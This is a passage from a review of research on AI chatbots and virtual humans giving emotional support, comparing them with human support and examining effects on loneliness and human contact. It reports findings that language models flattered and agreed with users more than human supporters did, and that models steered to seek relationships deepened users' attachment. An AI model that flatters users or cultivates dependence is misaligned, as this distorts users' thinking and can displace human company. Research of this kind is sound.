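| Pauw and colleagues | No comparison without Julie | Less anger and worry, better mood | Not tested |
| Klein and colleagues | Questionnaires that ignored feelings or let people vent | Longer play after sympathy | Not tested beyond the session |
| Choi and colleagues | A counselor with random expressions | Less anger with the expressive counselor | Not tested |
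| Virtual buddy | Less expressive versions | No clear difference | No difference to follow up |
| Loveys and colleagues | Other versions of Holly | Effect of the face on stress differed by gender | Not tested |
| Robot calls with caregivers | The same people before the calls | Better mood after calls, less stress | Not tested after the tenth call |

### Can too much comfort do harm?

Relief that fades quickly can be worth having if people can get it again whenever they need it. A person who can't sleep because of worry may not care whether a conversation has changed their outlook if it helps them get through the night.

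But talking about the same problem again and again can keep people upset about it. Psychologists call this co-rumination when two people do it together. According to Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, co-rumination is associated with closer friendships but also with more symptoms of depression. The friends comfort each other and go over what went wrong, but neither offers a different way to look at it.

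Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues also describe a study that followed women who had told someone about a distressing event. More than half were still talking about it three and six months later. How much they had talked at one stage predicted how much they would talk at the next, and this link grew stronger over time, from 0.34 to 0.61. How far they had recovered hardly predicted how much they would talk. The researchers concluded that the way the women talked about the event kept it unresolved, although a correlation can't prove this.

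An agent that is always available and always sympathetic could be very well suited to co-rumination. A virtual human that gives only emotional support would not get bored or suggest doing something about the problem, as a friend eventually does. The caregivers' robot partly avoided this by choosing a new topic for each call, but people who choose their own topics might return to the same worry every night.

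## Is an agent's support as good as a person's?

An AI's words of support are often at least as good as a stranger's, but people value them less when they know that an AI wrote them. The two effects are similar in size, so people who know who wrote the words often value support from an AI and from a human stranger about equally. None of the experiments compared an AI with a close friend.

A simple comparison of a chatbot with a person mixes two questions: whether the chatbot's words are as good, and whether the same words are worth as much coming from a machine. To separate them, researchers can vary who writes the replies and, independently, what they tell participants about the writer.

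There are good reasons to answer either yes or no. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a well-known model of intimacy, in which people grow close to someone whose response to their disclosure makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A program can produce a reply that fits someone's problem and treats their feelings as reasonable. But it is harder to feel cared for by something you believe can't care, so a message like "I've been thinking about you all day" is less comforting when it comes from a program.

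### A chatbot that was really a person

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment on this question, which Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Participants chatted online about either their schedule for the day or a concern and how they felt about it. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a person wrote all the replies because chatbots at the time could not respond well to people's troubles.

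After talking about their feelings, people felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer toward their conversation partner than after talking about their schedule. They disclosed as much and benefited as much whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a person.

This is better evidence than Pauw and colleagues' trial with Julie, in which everyone talked about something upsetting. Here, the schedule group also talked with a responsive partner, so company and the passing of time can't explain why the others felt better. But the benefits were immediate, and Zech and Rimé found that people can feel that talking helped without recovering any better.

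"The same degree" is a stronger claim than the experiment can support. *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the number of participants as 98. If the researchers divided them evenly, about 49 talked about their feelings, 25 of them with one supposed partner and 24 with the other. Even if those two groups had exactly the same average, the margin of error on the difference, in standard deviations, would be

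1.96 × √(1/25 + 1/24) ≈ 0.56.

The true difference could therefore be medium-sized in either direction. The experiment is even less informative about whether talking about feelings, rather than schedules, helps more with one partner than with the other. Answering that requires comparing two differences, which raises the margin of error to about 0.8.

Researchers would need about 550 people talking about their feelings, eleven times as many as Ho and her colleagues had, to show that the label changes the benefit by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Their result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is consistent with the smaller effects that later experiments found.

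### Six students and six invented ones

Once language models could write the replies, researchers could vary both who wrote them and who participants were told had written them. Kleinert and colleagues did this with 492 students in Germany, who each spent about 15 minutes answering questions online with a partner of the same gender. Participants typed an answer to each question, then read their partner's answer. Some had eight small-talk questions, and the others had eight deep-talk questions, on topics such as their most treasured memory and what they valued most in a friendship.

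Participants received replies that had been written in advance. Six students wrote the human replies in a laboratory. For the AI's replies, the researchers asked Google's PaLM 2, in February 2024, to invent six students and answer as each of them. The software sometimes made participants wait a few seconds for a reply so that the exchange would seem live.

Afterward, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with the circles overlapping more in each picture. The table gives the average ratings, where 9 is the closest.

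| Who wrote the answers | Small talk, labeled human | Deep talk, labeled human | Deep talk, labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.33 | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 3.82 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students after deep talk (d of about 0.36). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people tend to think of emotion as specific to humans. After small talk, participants felt somewhat closer to the students, but that difference was not significant.

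Participants felt less close to their partner when told it was an AI (d ≈ 0.24). Closeness still rose during the exchange, by about 1.0 point with a partner labeled AI and 1.2 points with one labeled human.

The figures in the last column are calculated from the averages that Kleinert and colleagues give for each label and each writer. They allow a comparison between participants who were correctly told who wrote the answers, which matters more in practice. Those who read students' answers averaged 3.85, while those who read the AI's averaged about 3.7. With roughly 80 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, and the true difference could be a small advantage for the AI or a modest one for the students.

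The table also suggests that the AI's advantage may have disappeared once participants knew it was an AI, but the researchers' test of whether the label mattered more for the AI's answers than for the students' was not significant (p = 0.155).

### Why did the AI seem closer?

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better in deep talk because it disclosed more. They measured disclosure with software that calculates the share of words about oneself, emotions and other people. The AI's answers averaged 38.0 and the students' 32.3, although the two were about equally long.

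This index is a crude measure of disclosure. "I love my friends and my family" would score very high and "the bottles are behind the boiler" would score zero, although the second might be far more intimate. The index shows that the AI wrote more about feelings and relationships, which doesn't necessarily mean that it revealed more.

The students also had a reason to hold back that the AI did not. They wrote their answers in a room with nine other people, and the researchers had already told them that one of those people would read the answers. This is close to the situation in which people most fear disclosure. PaLM 2's invented students had no reputation to protect. Kleinert and colleagues make a similar general point that opening up is risky for people but not for an AI. Students writing anonymously to someone they would never meet might have matched the AI.

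Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher on the index, but the index accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. The experiment also used just twelve sets of deep-talk answers, six from the AI and six from students, so any other difference between the two groups, such as smoother writing or a more cheerful tone, would produce the same correlation. Participants' own answers scored slightly higher when they were reading the AI's answers (34.8 against 33.3). This would fit the give-and-take that social penetration theory describes, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

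Participants wrote less when their partner was labeled AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198 for a partner labeled human, but their scores on the disclosure index were the same. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign that people were less motivated to talk to an AI. Participants who wrote more also felt closer to their partner, but it is unclear which caused the other. Warren-Smith and colleagues also found that people gave shorter answers to a partner introduced as a chatbot.

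The partners' answers were prepared in advance, so they never responded to what a participant wrote. A participant could describe a parent's death and then read about the partner's favorite holiday. The experiment tests how people feel about a partner who confides in them, rather than one who listens. This may have hidden a weakness in either the agent or the human partner, since a good listener has to react to what the other person says.

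The AI also wrote as if it were human, so participants who knew it was an AI were reading about treasured memories it didn't have. This may have made the AI label more damaging than it would be for an AI that spoke as itself. PaLM 2 was already out of date when the results appeared in January 2026, so the experiment probably underestimates how well current models write.

### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied an everyday use of AI, in which a person describes a problem and the AI responds. They asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their lives, then sent each of them a reply written by either an AI or a person. Each reply was labeled as written by an AI or by a person, sometimes falsely.

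The AI's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at recognizing their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says the two effects were similar in size and "essentially cancel each other out". Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt equally heard by the AI and the human writers when the labels were truthful. This agrees with the figures implied by Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment measured closeness rather than feeling heard.

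A follow-up study by Yin and colleagues suggests why the AI's replies worked better. Independent raters found that the AI kept to emotional support, while people were quicker to offer practical suggestions. Someone who has just lost a job may want sympathy before advice on updating a résumé.

Support is meant to do more than make people feel heard, though. If Rimé is right that people recover by coming to see an event differently, an AI that avoids suggestions and concentrates on validation could score well on a questionnaire about feeling heard without changing the thoughts that upset people. The AI's replies did leave people more hopeful and less distressed, but it's hard to predict from one message how they would feel a week later.

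The human writers in Yin and colleagues' study had no training, and more skilled people would be harder for an AI to outperform. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared an AI with crisis responders, who comfort people for much of their work, and with others whose replies had been among the best of a larger set. Outside observers still rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. But these observers were judging replies meant to comfort someone else and didn't need the comfort themselves.

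PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes another experiment with outside observers, who rated transcripts of therapy by humans and by AI. They preferred the AI transcripts until the researchers revealed which was which, then rated the human ones much higher for empathy, professionalism and even factual correctness. The facts in a transcript do not change when a reader learns who wrote it, so at least the shift in correctness ratings looks like prejudice. Participants may also have been embarrassed to discover that they had preferred a machine's therapy, and the last round of ratings gave them a chance to correct this.

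### The same words with a different label

Several researchers have kept the words identical and changed only whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a person, which is the clearest test of the label's effect. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports the largest set of these experiments. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers attributed them to either an AI or a person.

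Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that people rated replies as empathetic whether they were labelled as written by a person or by AI, but more so with the human label. Replies with that label also left people feeling more comforted, validated, happy and understood, and less annoyed or disturbed. The headline overstates the difference, because ratings for replies labelled as AI were lower, but not low.

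Participants were also willing to wait longer for a reply from a person when they could have had one from an AI immediately. Because waiting is inconvenient, this is better evidence that they wanted a human reply than a statement that human replies feel more empathetic, which people may make only because it sounds right.

Participants felt less supported by a person's reply when they thought the person had used an AI to help write it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar effect for medical advice. About 1,050 people judged advice labeled as coming from a human doctor, an AI, or a doctor using an AI.

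| Rating | Doctor's lead over AI | Doctor's lead over doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | d = 0.27 | d = 0.26 |
| Reliability | d = 0.28 | d = 0.29 |
| Ease of understanding | No difference | No difference |

People responded as poorly to advice from a doctor using an AI as to advice from an AI alone, so simply having a human involved wasn't enough to improve their response. Perhaps they suspected that the AI had done the work and the doctor had only passed it on. If so, a friend who sends a polished message of sympathy may get less credit than one who sends three clumsy lines, because the reader may suspect that an AI wrote the polished one.

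The AI label made no difference to how easy the advice was to understand. People can judge clarity from the words alone, but they have to guess whether the writer cared about them or knew the subject. The effect on empathy was about the same size as the effect on closeness in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment. For a single reply or a short exchange, an AI label seems to lower ratings of empathy and closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

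### Which would people choose?

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to an AI, and they decide whether to do so. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human and an AI in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three of their four studies, people imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "human" or a deck marked "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives, chose a human or an AI to respond to each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

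| Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined (152 people) | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| Imagined (196 students) | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.84 |
| Imagined (195 students) | Crisis responders and other good writers | 62% | 0.21 |
| Their own (148 people) | Strangers recruited online | 58% | 0.26 |

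The last column shows ratings of overall quality for the first study and of feeling heard for the others. In all four studies, people chose a human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox.

The preference for humans was weak. Participants chose the human deck 57% of the time, or in 11 or 12 of 20 situations, and many may have alternated between decks out of curiosity. Preferences also varied from person to person. In the study of real situations, 48% chose a human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly.

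The AI's lead depended heavily on who it was compared with. It was large against student assistants who had to write dozens of replies to imaginary people, and about a quarter of that size against crisis responders and writers selected for their empathy. A finding that AI is "better than humans" at support may mostly reflect how much effort the humans made.

Participants rated the AI's replies as more effortful than the human ones, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more it made them feel heard. It is strange to credit a program with effort, and Wenger and colleagues suggest that some people may have answered as if the AI were a person. In two of the studies, effort mattered more for human replies than for the AI's. This supports the idea that people value human sympathy partly because it takes effort to give, but it also means that they don't value a careless reply more because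 a human wrote it.

The ratings have a weakness, because participants read only replies from the source they had just chosen. Someone might choose a human after their father's death and the AI for a sprained ankle, which is easier to reply to well. People who choose the AI may also be predisposed to like its replies. The studies by Yin and colleagues avoid this problem because participants did not choose who replied. In those studies, when replies were truthfully labelled, the AI's were rated about the same as the human ones instead of higher.

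No one had a relationship with the writer, either. Support from a stranger lacks what may be the main advantage of human support, a supporter who knows you and will still be there next week. Wenger and colleagues point out that support from a familiar AI is also untested, and some people have talked to the same AI companion for years.

### When the speaker draws back

A single reply can't show how a supporter behaves as a conversation changes. People may confess something painful and then retreat to a safer subject, and a tactful listener usually lets them.

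Kwok and colleagues compared the replies of eight language models with those of human supporters as speakers disclosed more or less about themselves. The models ranged from GPT-4.1 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model talked to simulated users, played by another language model, whose remarks followed a set pattern across the four levels of disclosure. The remarks became steadily more intimate in one pattern, less intimate in another, and first more and then less intimate in a third. The human replies came from an existing collection of emotional support conversations, from which the researchers selected passages with similar patterns. Three of the eight models then scored all the replies, including their own, for behaviors such as validating feelings or accepting the speaker's view of a situation.

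All eight models showed more empathy and agreement than the human supporters, whatever course the conversation took. They also did more to keep the conversation going. This fits Yin and colleagues' findings on AI and emotional support. However, so much agreement may make it harder for people to see their problem differently.

Besides comparing these overall levels, the researchers tested whether each model's behavior rose and fell in the same pattern as the humans'. The table shows how many of the eight models had a significantly different pattern.

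| Behavior | Speaker opens up | Speaker draws back | Speaker opens up, then draws back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the speaker's view | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreeing or flattering | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validating feelings | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On these behaviors, the models were mostly similar to people when the speaker was opening up and differed from them when the speaker drew back. An exception was a second measure of validation, from a different test, on which seven models differed from people when the speaker opened up and only four when the speaker drew back.

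In one transcript of a human conversation, a supporter told someone who was anxious about a test that the anxiety was perfectly valid. When the person went on to talk about the result, the supporter just asked for the score, and became reassuring again only when the person turned to self-criticism. GPT-4.1 behaved differently with a simulated user who was building a loft on a tight budget. When the user mentioned the budget early on, the model praised the plan as a "smart move". After the user had confided something painful, the model responded to another remark about the budget with sympathy about how tough it is when a goal seems to keep moving away.

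GPT-5.6 Sol went further. A simulated user told it about panic attacks while working on a project, then spent several turns discussing schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user said they needed to find the project's grading instructions, the model advised them on what to do if "searching starts another panic attack".

Some people would be touched that the model remembered their panic attacks. Others would feel they could no longer ask about homework without being treated as a patient, and might regret mentioning the attacks. Kwok and colleagues did not ask people how they would react, and simulated users can't have either reaction. If the second reaction is common, it could discourage disclosure, because one attraction of confiding in a stranger is that the subject does not come up again.

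The effect faded fairly slowly. The researchers tested four models for this and found 38 differences between how they behaved just after an intimate disclosure and how they behaved in a conversation that had stayed shallow. After the user made four more shallow remarks, 30 of these differences were still detectable, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

The comparison with people is less controlled than the comparisons between models. The human supporters talked to different people about different problems, so those differences may explain part of the contrast. The researchers found that their way of matching the conversations had little effect on the results.

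### When does the label matter?

Whether people think they are talking to a chatbot or a person seems to matter more for some outcomes than for others. Ho (2018), in *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, followed up her earlier experiment by varying both the supposed partner and whether the replies validated or dismissed people's feelings. How people felt right away depended only on the replies, but how they disclosed and how they fared afterward also depended on whether they thought their partner was a chatbot. Ho writes in Public Health Post that in some conversations a chatbot may be more distracting than a person and "ultimately worse". Since nearly all the other experiments measured only immediate reactions, they may have missed the outcomes that this belief affects most.

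How much relief people get may also depend on whether their partner seems supportive. In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, participants discussed something stressful with a chatbot or a person, and emotional support reduced their stress and worry by making the partner seem more supportive. If an AI label makes the same words seem less supportive, as Rubin and colleagues' results imply, it should also make them slightly less calming. The loss would probably be small, because the label only reduces how supportive the words seem, and perceived support is only one step toward relief.

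In Yin and colleagues' study, the AI label carried less of a penalty among people who felt positive about AI. Wakslak wonders whether the penalty will shrink as people get used to AI. In an exploratory analysis, Kleinert and colleagues found that students who cared more about the welfare of people and nature felt closer to a partner labeled human, but no closer to one labeled AI.

A newer trial of a mental health chatbot, *Beyond the Assigned Label*, found that the label did not significantly affect how empathetic the chatbot seemed, how satisfied people were or how much the session helped. The researchers warn that this does not show that the two labels are equivalent. They did not check whether participants noticed or believed the label, so it may have had no effect because people didn't take it in.

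How well an agent's support compares with a person's probably also depends on the subject. Treasured memories, a bad week at work and the death of a parent are personal or painful, but few people are ashamed of them. People discussing such subjects gain little from a listener who can't judge, and they lose the comfort of one who cares. Most of the experiments in this section used subjects of this kind, so they tested the AI label where it was most likely to be a disadvantage. Someone who hides his drinking from his wife might willingly accept less sympathy to avoid being judged.

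## Can an agent satisfy the need for company?

Talking to an agent can make people feel less lonely for a while. But in trials lasting two or three weeks, daily conversations with a chatbot did not reduce loneliness more than writing a journal or playing word games did. It is less clear whether agents draw people away from human company, but a large 2026 trial suggests that even using ChatGPT for everyday tasks does so slightly.

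### Social snacking

People differ in their need to belong, meaning how strongly they want acceptance and close ties. When nobody is around, they can ease this need with substitutes, such as looking at a photograph of a friend or rereading a message from someone they love. Psychologists call this social snacking because the relief doesn't last long.

In *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018) tested whether a virtual agent can partly satisfy the need for company. Their 79 participants interacted with an agent whose body language was either socially responsive or not. Overall, responsive body language made no difference to how much rapport or connection people felt with the agent. But people with a high need to belong were less willing to take part in social activities afterward if the agent had been responsive.

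Krämer and colleagues conclude that a responsive agent can reduce the need for social contact, but oddly, it did so without making people feel more connected to it. The study also compared only a responsive agent with an unresponsive one and had no group that met neither. People who badly want acceptance may have felt snubbed by the unresponsive agent and looked forward to human company more as a result. That could explain the difference even if the responsive agent did not reduce anyone's need for company. The effect also appeared only among people with a certain personality, and with about 40 people per agent, it could be due to chance.

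Even if the result is real, it has two very different interpretations. Suppose someone talks to a responsive agent on Friday afternoon and then decides not to go out. They may be content, as if they had spent the afternoon with friends. Or the agent may have dulled their urge for company just enough to keep them at home, and they may be lonelier by Sunday. If researchers only ask people right after the conversation how willing they are to socialize, both groups will give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track how much time people spend with others over the following weeks and how lonely they are at the end.

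| What the agent does | Time spent with people | Loneliness weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the need | Lower or unchanged | Lower |
| Displaces human contact | Lower | Unchanged or higher |
| Gives relief that wears off | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In a two-week study from Lara Christoforakos's dissertation, people who talked to a chatbot for longer and more intensively felt more connected to it, partly because it seemed more human to them. Those who felt more connected did not report less desire to socialize with other people. This is mildly reassuring, but the lack of a correlation doesn't rule out an effect. Sociable people may bond more easily with both chatbots and people, which could hide a real loss of interest in human company.

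### After being left out

People may especially need company after others reject them. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) simulated mild rejection with a fake social network. Participants wrote a short profile and saw it next to the profiles of six other students, all invented. The others received four "likes" on average, while the participant received one. About three-quarters of participants felt at least slightly excluded, and their mood got worse.

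Half of the 128 participants then talked to Rose, an animated chatbot with a synthetic voice, mostly by choosing replies from a menu. The rest answered the same eight questions in a questionnaire that only acknowledged each answer. If someone said the others had not liked their profile, the questionnaire displayed "Thank you for letting us know." Rose said it was sorry, told them not to take it personally, and suggested that the others had probably been distracted.

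Afterward, average mood was 3.77 out of 7 with Rose and 3.45 with the questionnaire (d = 0.37), though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.72. Both averages were slightly below the middle of the scale. The researchers had used a different mood scale earlier, so they could not tell how far people's mood had recovered.

The questionnaire let everyone report how they felt, so this trial had a better comparison group than the one with Julie, the virtual human who talked to people about their anger and worry. But Rose also had a face, a voice and some jokes, any of which could have cheered people up. Its remark about the others being distracted offered a new way to see the event, not just sympathy. Raveendhran and Foulk, who studied similarly small slights, suggest that support from an AI can also work well because people expect so little feeling from it.

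Neuroscience News' *Friendly Chats Mitigate Social Exclusion Effects* describes an experiment in which people recovered from exclusion faster if they then talked to a friend face to face. Even a reminder that they would soon talk to a friend helped. Such a reminder is a kind of social snack, except that a real meeting follows it. The evidence that talking to an unknown peer helped was less conclusive.

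De Gennaro and colleagues measured mood, so their results don't show that Rose satisfied anyone's need to belong. They also worried about what Krämer's result might mean for chronically lonely people, who may already avoid others for fear of rejection. An agent that never rejects anyone could be especially attractive to them, and could leave them with even less reason to seek out other people.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

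Companion apps such as Replika offer users an artificial friend or romantic partner, and many users seem to want company from them. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that nearly 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Reviews that mentioned loneliness also had higher ratings, though people whom an app fails to help may stop using it without writing a review.

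De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such conversations reduce loneliness by asking people to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways, including talking to a chatbot. The researchers built the chatbot on GPT-3 and instructed it to be a talkative companion. People rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
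| Chatting with an AI (54 people) | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human (32) | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person (46) | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube (37) | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing (58) | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI clearly did better than sitting alone with nothing to do, which made people lonelier. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it did as well as a person and better than YouTube, but the groups were too small to establish either. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points more with the AI than with YouTube, and the reported test results imply a margin of error of about 4.7 points. For the comparison with a person, the margin is about 6.6 points. That person was also a stranger, another paid participant.

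People who thought the AI was human had the largest drop, but the difference between them and those who knew it was an AI could easily be due to chance. The researchers also excluded the 63% who saw through the deception, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting or had unusually good conversations.

A much larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects loneliness. Everyone talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built on GPT-4. One version was a caring companion, another was a formal assistant that showed no emotion, and the third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the third. The companion's advantage was d = 0.38 over the assistant and 0.50 over the third version.

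People also felt more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 versus 25 out of 100), and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in loneliness. Warm conversation therefore seems to relieve loneliness more than useful conversation does, at least for the next few minutes. All the versions were openly AI, so people can evidently get this relief without believing that a person is listening.

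### Does the relief add up?

If each conversation left people slightly less lonely, daily conversations could eventually make them much less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues tested this for a week. Of the people who completed the study, 314 talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only answered the loneliness questions.

Loneliness in the first group averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, a small effect (d = 0.20) that appeared every day. But the relief did not seem to build up. Scores after the conversation fell by four points between the second and fifth days, but so did the scores of people who had no chatbot. Their scores ranged from 33.1 to 37.1 on the three days with published figures, so the chatbot users seem to have started each conversation about as lonely as people without a chatbot. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026),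 describes the effect more cautiously than the draft did, as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

An hour of relief still matters to someone who feels lonely every evening. But in longer trials, companions have done badly at making people less lonely in general.

In one study, 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. The researchers had designed Sam to be consistently supportive, following research on relationships (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Only the students who texted another student became less lonely (UBC News, 2026, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). Their loneliness fell by about 9% (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for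 Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

The human partner was more than a stranger. Metko, who summarized the research for the newsletter BrainPost, notes that the student pairs met in person at the start. They were also new to the same university at the same time, so each had found a possible friend. In the week after the trial, the share of students who kept writing to their partner was more than twice the share who kept writing to Sam. But negative mood fell in both groups compared with the journal group. As with Julie and Rose, a chatbot seems to be better at relieving a bad mood than at providing company.

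*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes another trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. People who wanted social connection tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it that way were more likely to say that it had affected how they dealt with others. This link is a correlation, and it could reflect a general tendency to see social meaning in things.

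Neither trial rules out a small benefit. With about 100 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a true effect of d = 0.2 about seven times in ten. But the trials make it unlikely that the relief from each conversation adds up to a large benefit, since 14 or 21 conversations should have been enough for one to appear.

### Being assigned a chatbot and choosing to use it

The largest trial of regular chatbot use produced some of the most alarming claims about loneliness, but these did not come from its randomized part. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the trial, which recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

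The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. People typed to ChatGPT, spoke to a version with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with a more expressive voice. They discussed personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal topics, or whatever they liked.

By the end of the study, participants on average were slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. This is roughly what we would expect if ChatGPT had met some of their need for company. But every group used ChatGPT, so there was no control group without it, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

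The differences between the assigned conditions were small. People who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation at most, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. So it is hard to argue that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

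These figures also adjust for how long people used ChatGPT, which partly undoes the random assignment. People who spoke to it used it for longer (5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the voice) than people who typed (4.4 minutes), so comparing people who spent the same time on it means comparing unusually keen typists with speakers who were not unusually keen. Those typists may have been lonelier from the start in ways the questionnaires missed.

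More worryingly, people who chose to spend more time on ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialized less and became more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found the clearest changes among the heaviest users in the same trial.

However, the trial did not randomly assign people to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends halfway through the month may become lonelier, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT affects neither their loneliness nor how many people they see. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day does not account for this, because the breakup came later. Even the heaviest users averaged no more than 28 minutes a day, and the overall average was 5.3 minutes, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a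 companion for hours.

Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Even among heavy users of its voice mode, most people rarely or never had emotional conversations, while a small group had them regularly. An average across all users could therefore hide serious effects on a few. In the researchers' survey of more than 4,000 users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, but those who did were more likely to seek support from it and show it affection.

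Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, among whom emotional use is more common. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided more in them at the second survey spent less time with people in person. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

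We would expect this pattern if chatbots displace human contact, but it could also arise if people with little company turn to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. The links were also weak. A person who used chatbots one standard deviation more than another had about 0.17 standard deviations less contact with people, which in turn went with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those with low well-being at the start were more likely to come back.

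### Missing it more and enjoying it less

Even if loneliness makes some people use chatbots heavily, the chatbot's design may still affect how attached they become. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long experiment in which researchers adjusted a language model's internal signals to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to different degrees.

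In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people became more attached to the versions of the AI that sought a relationship, though attachment was highest with a moderate version rather than the most extreme one. Distress at the thought of separation grew by about 1.9 percentage points a week on average, even as people felt less understood by the AI and less connected to it, by about 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

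In a growing friendship, we would expect people to miss each other more and feel closer. Here the two did not increase together, which looks more like a habit than a friendship. The habit may not be especially strong, though, because in the trial with word games, a follow-up four weeks later found that the games had been more habit-forming than the AI companion.

### What happens when people give up AI

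Researchers can also test displacement by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

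People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who didn't, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also had more in-person interactions (0.18) and felt more supported by the people around them (0.10). Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Their emotional state and overall well-being did not change significantly.

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. But unlike Krämer's experiment, the trial measured both loneliness and contact with people over several weeks. Contact rose and loneliness fell when participants went without AI, as we would expect if AI had been displacing human contact.

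Most of these people did not use AI for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a sister how long to roast a chicken may miss hearing about her week. If this explains the result, an agent can reduce human contact without satisfying the need for it.

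Other explanations are possible. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable or tried harder to be. Some credited more free time or fewer distractions, so giving up another absorbing app might have had a similar effect. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but Zhao and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for this.

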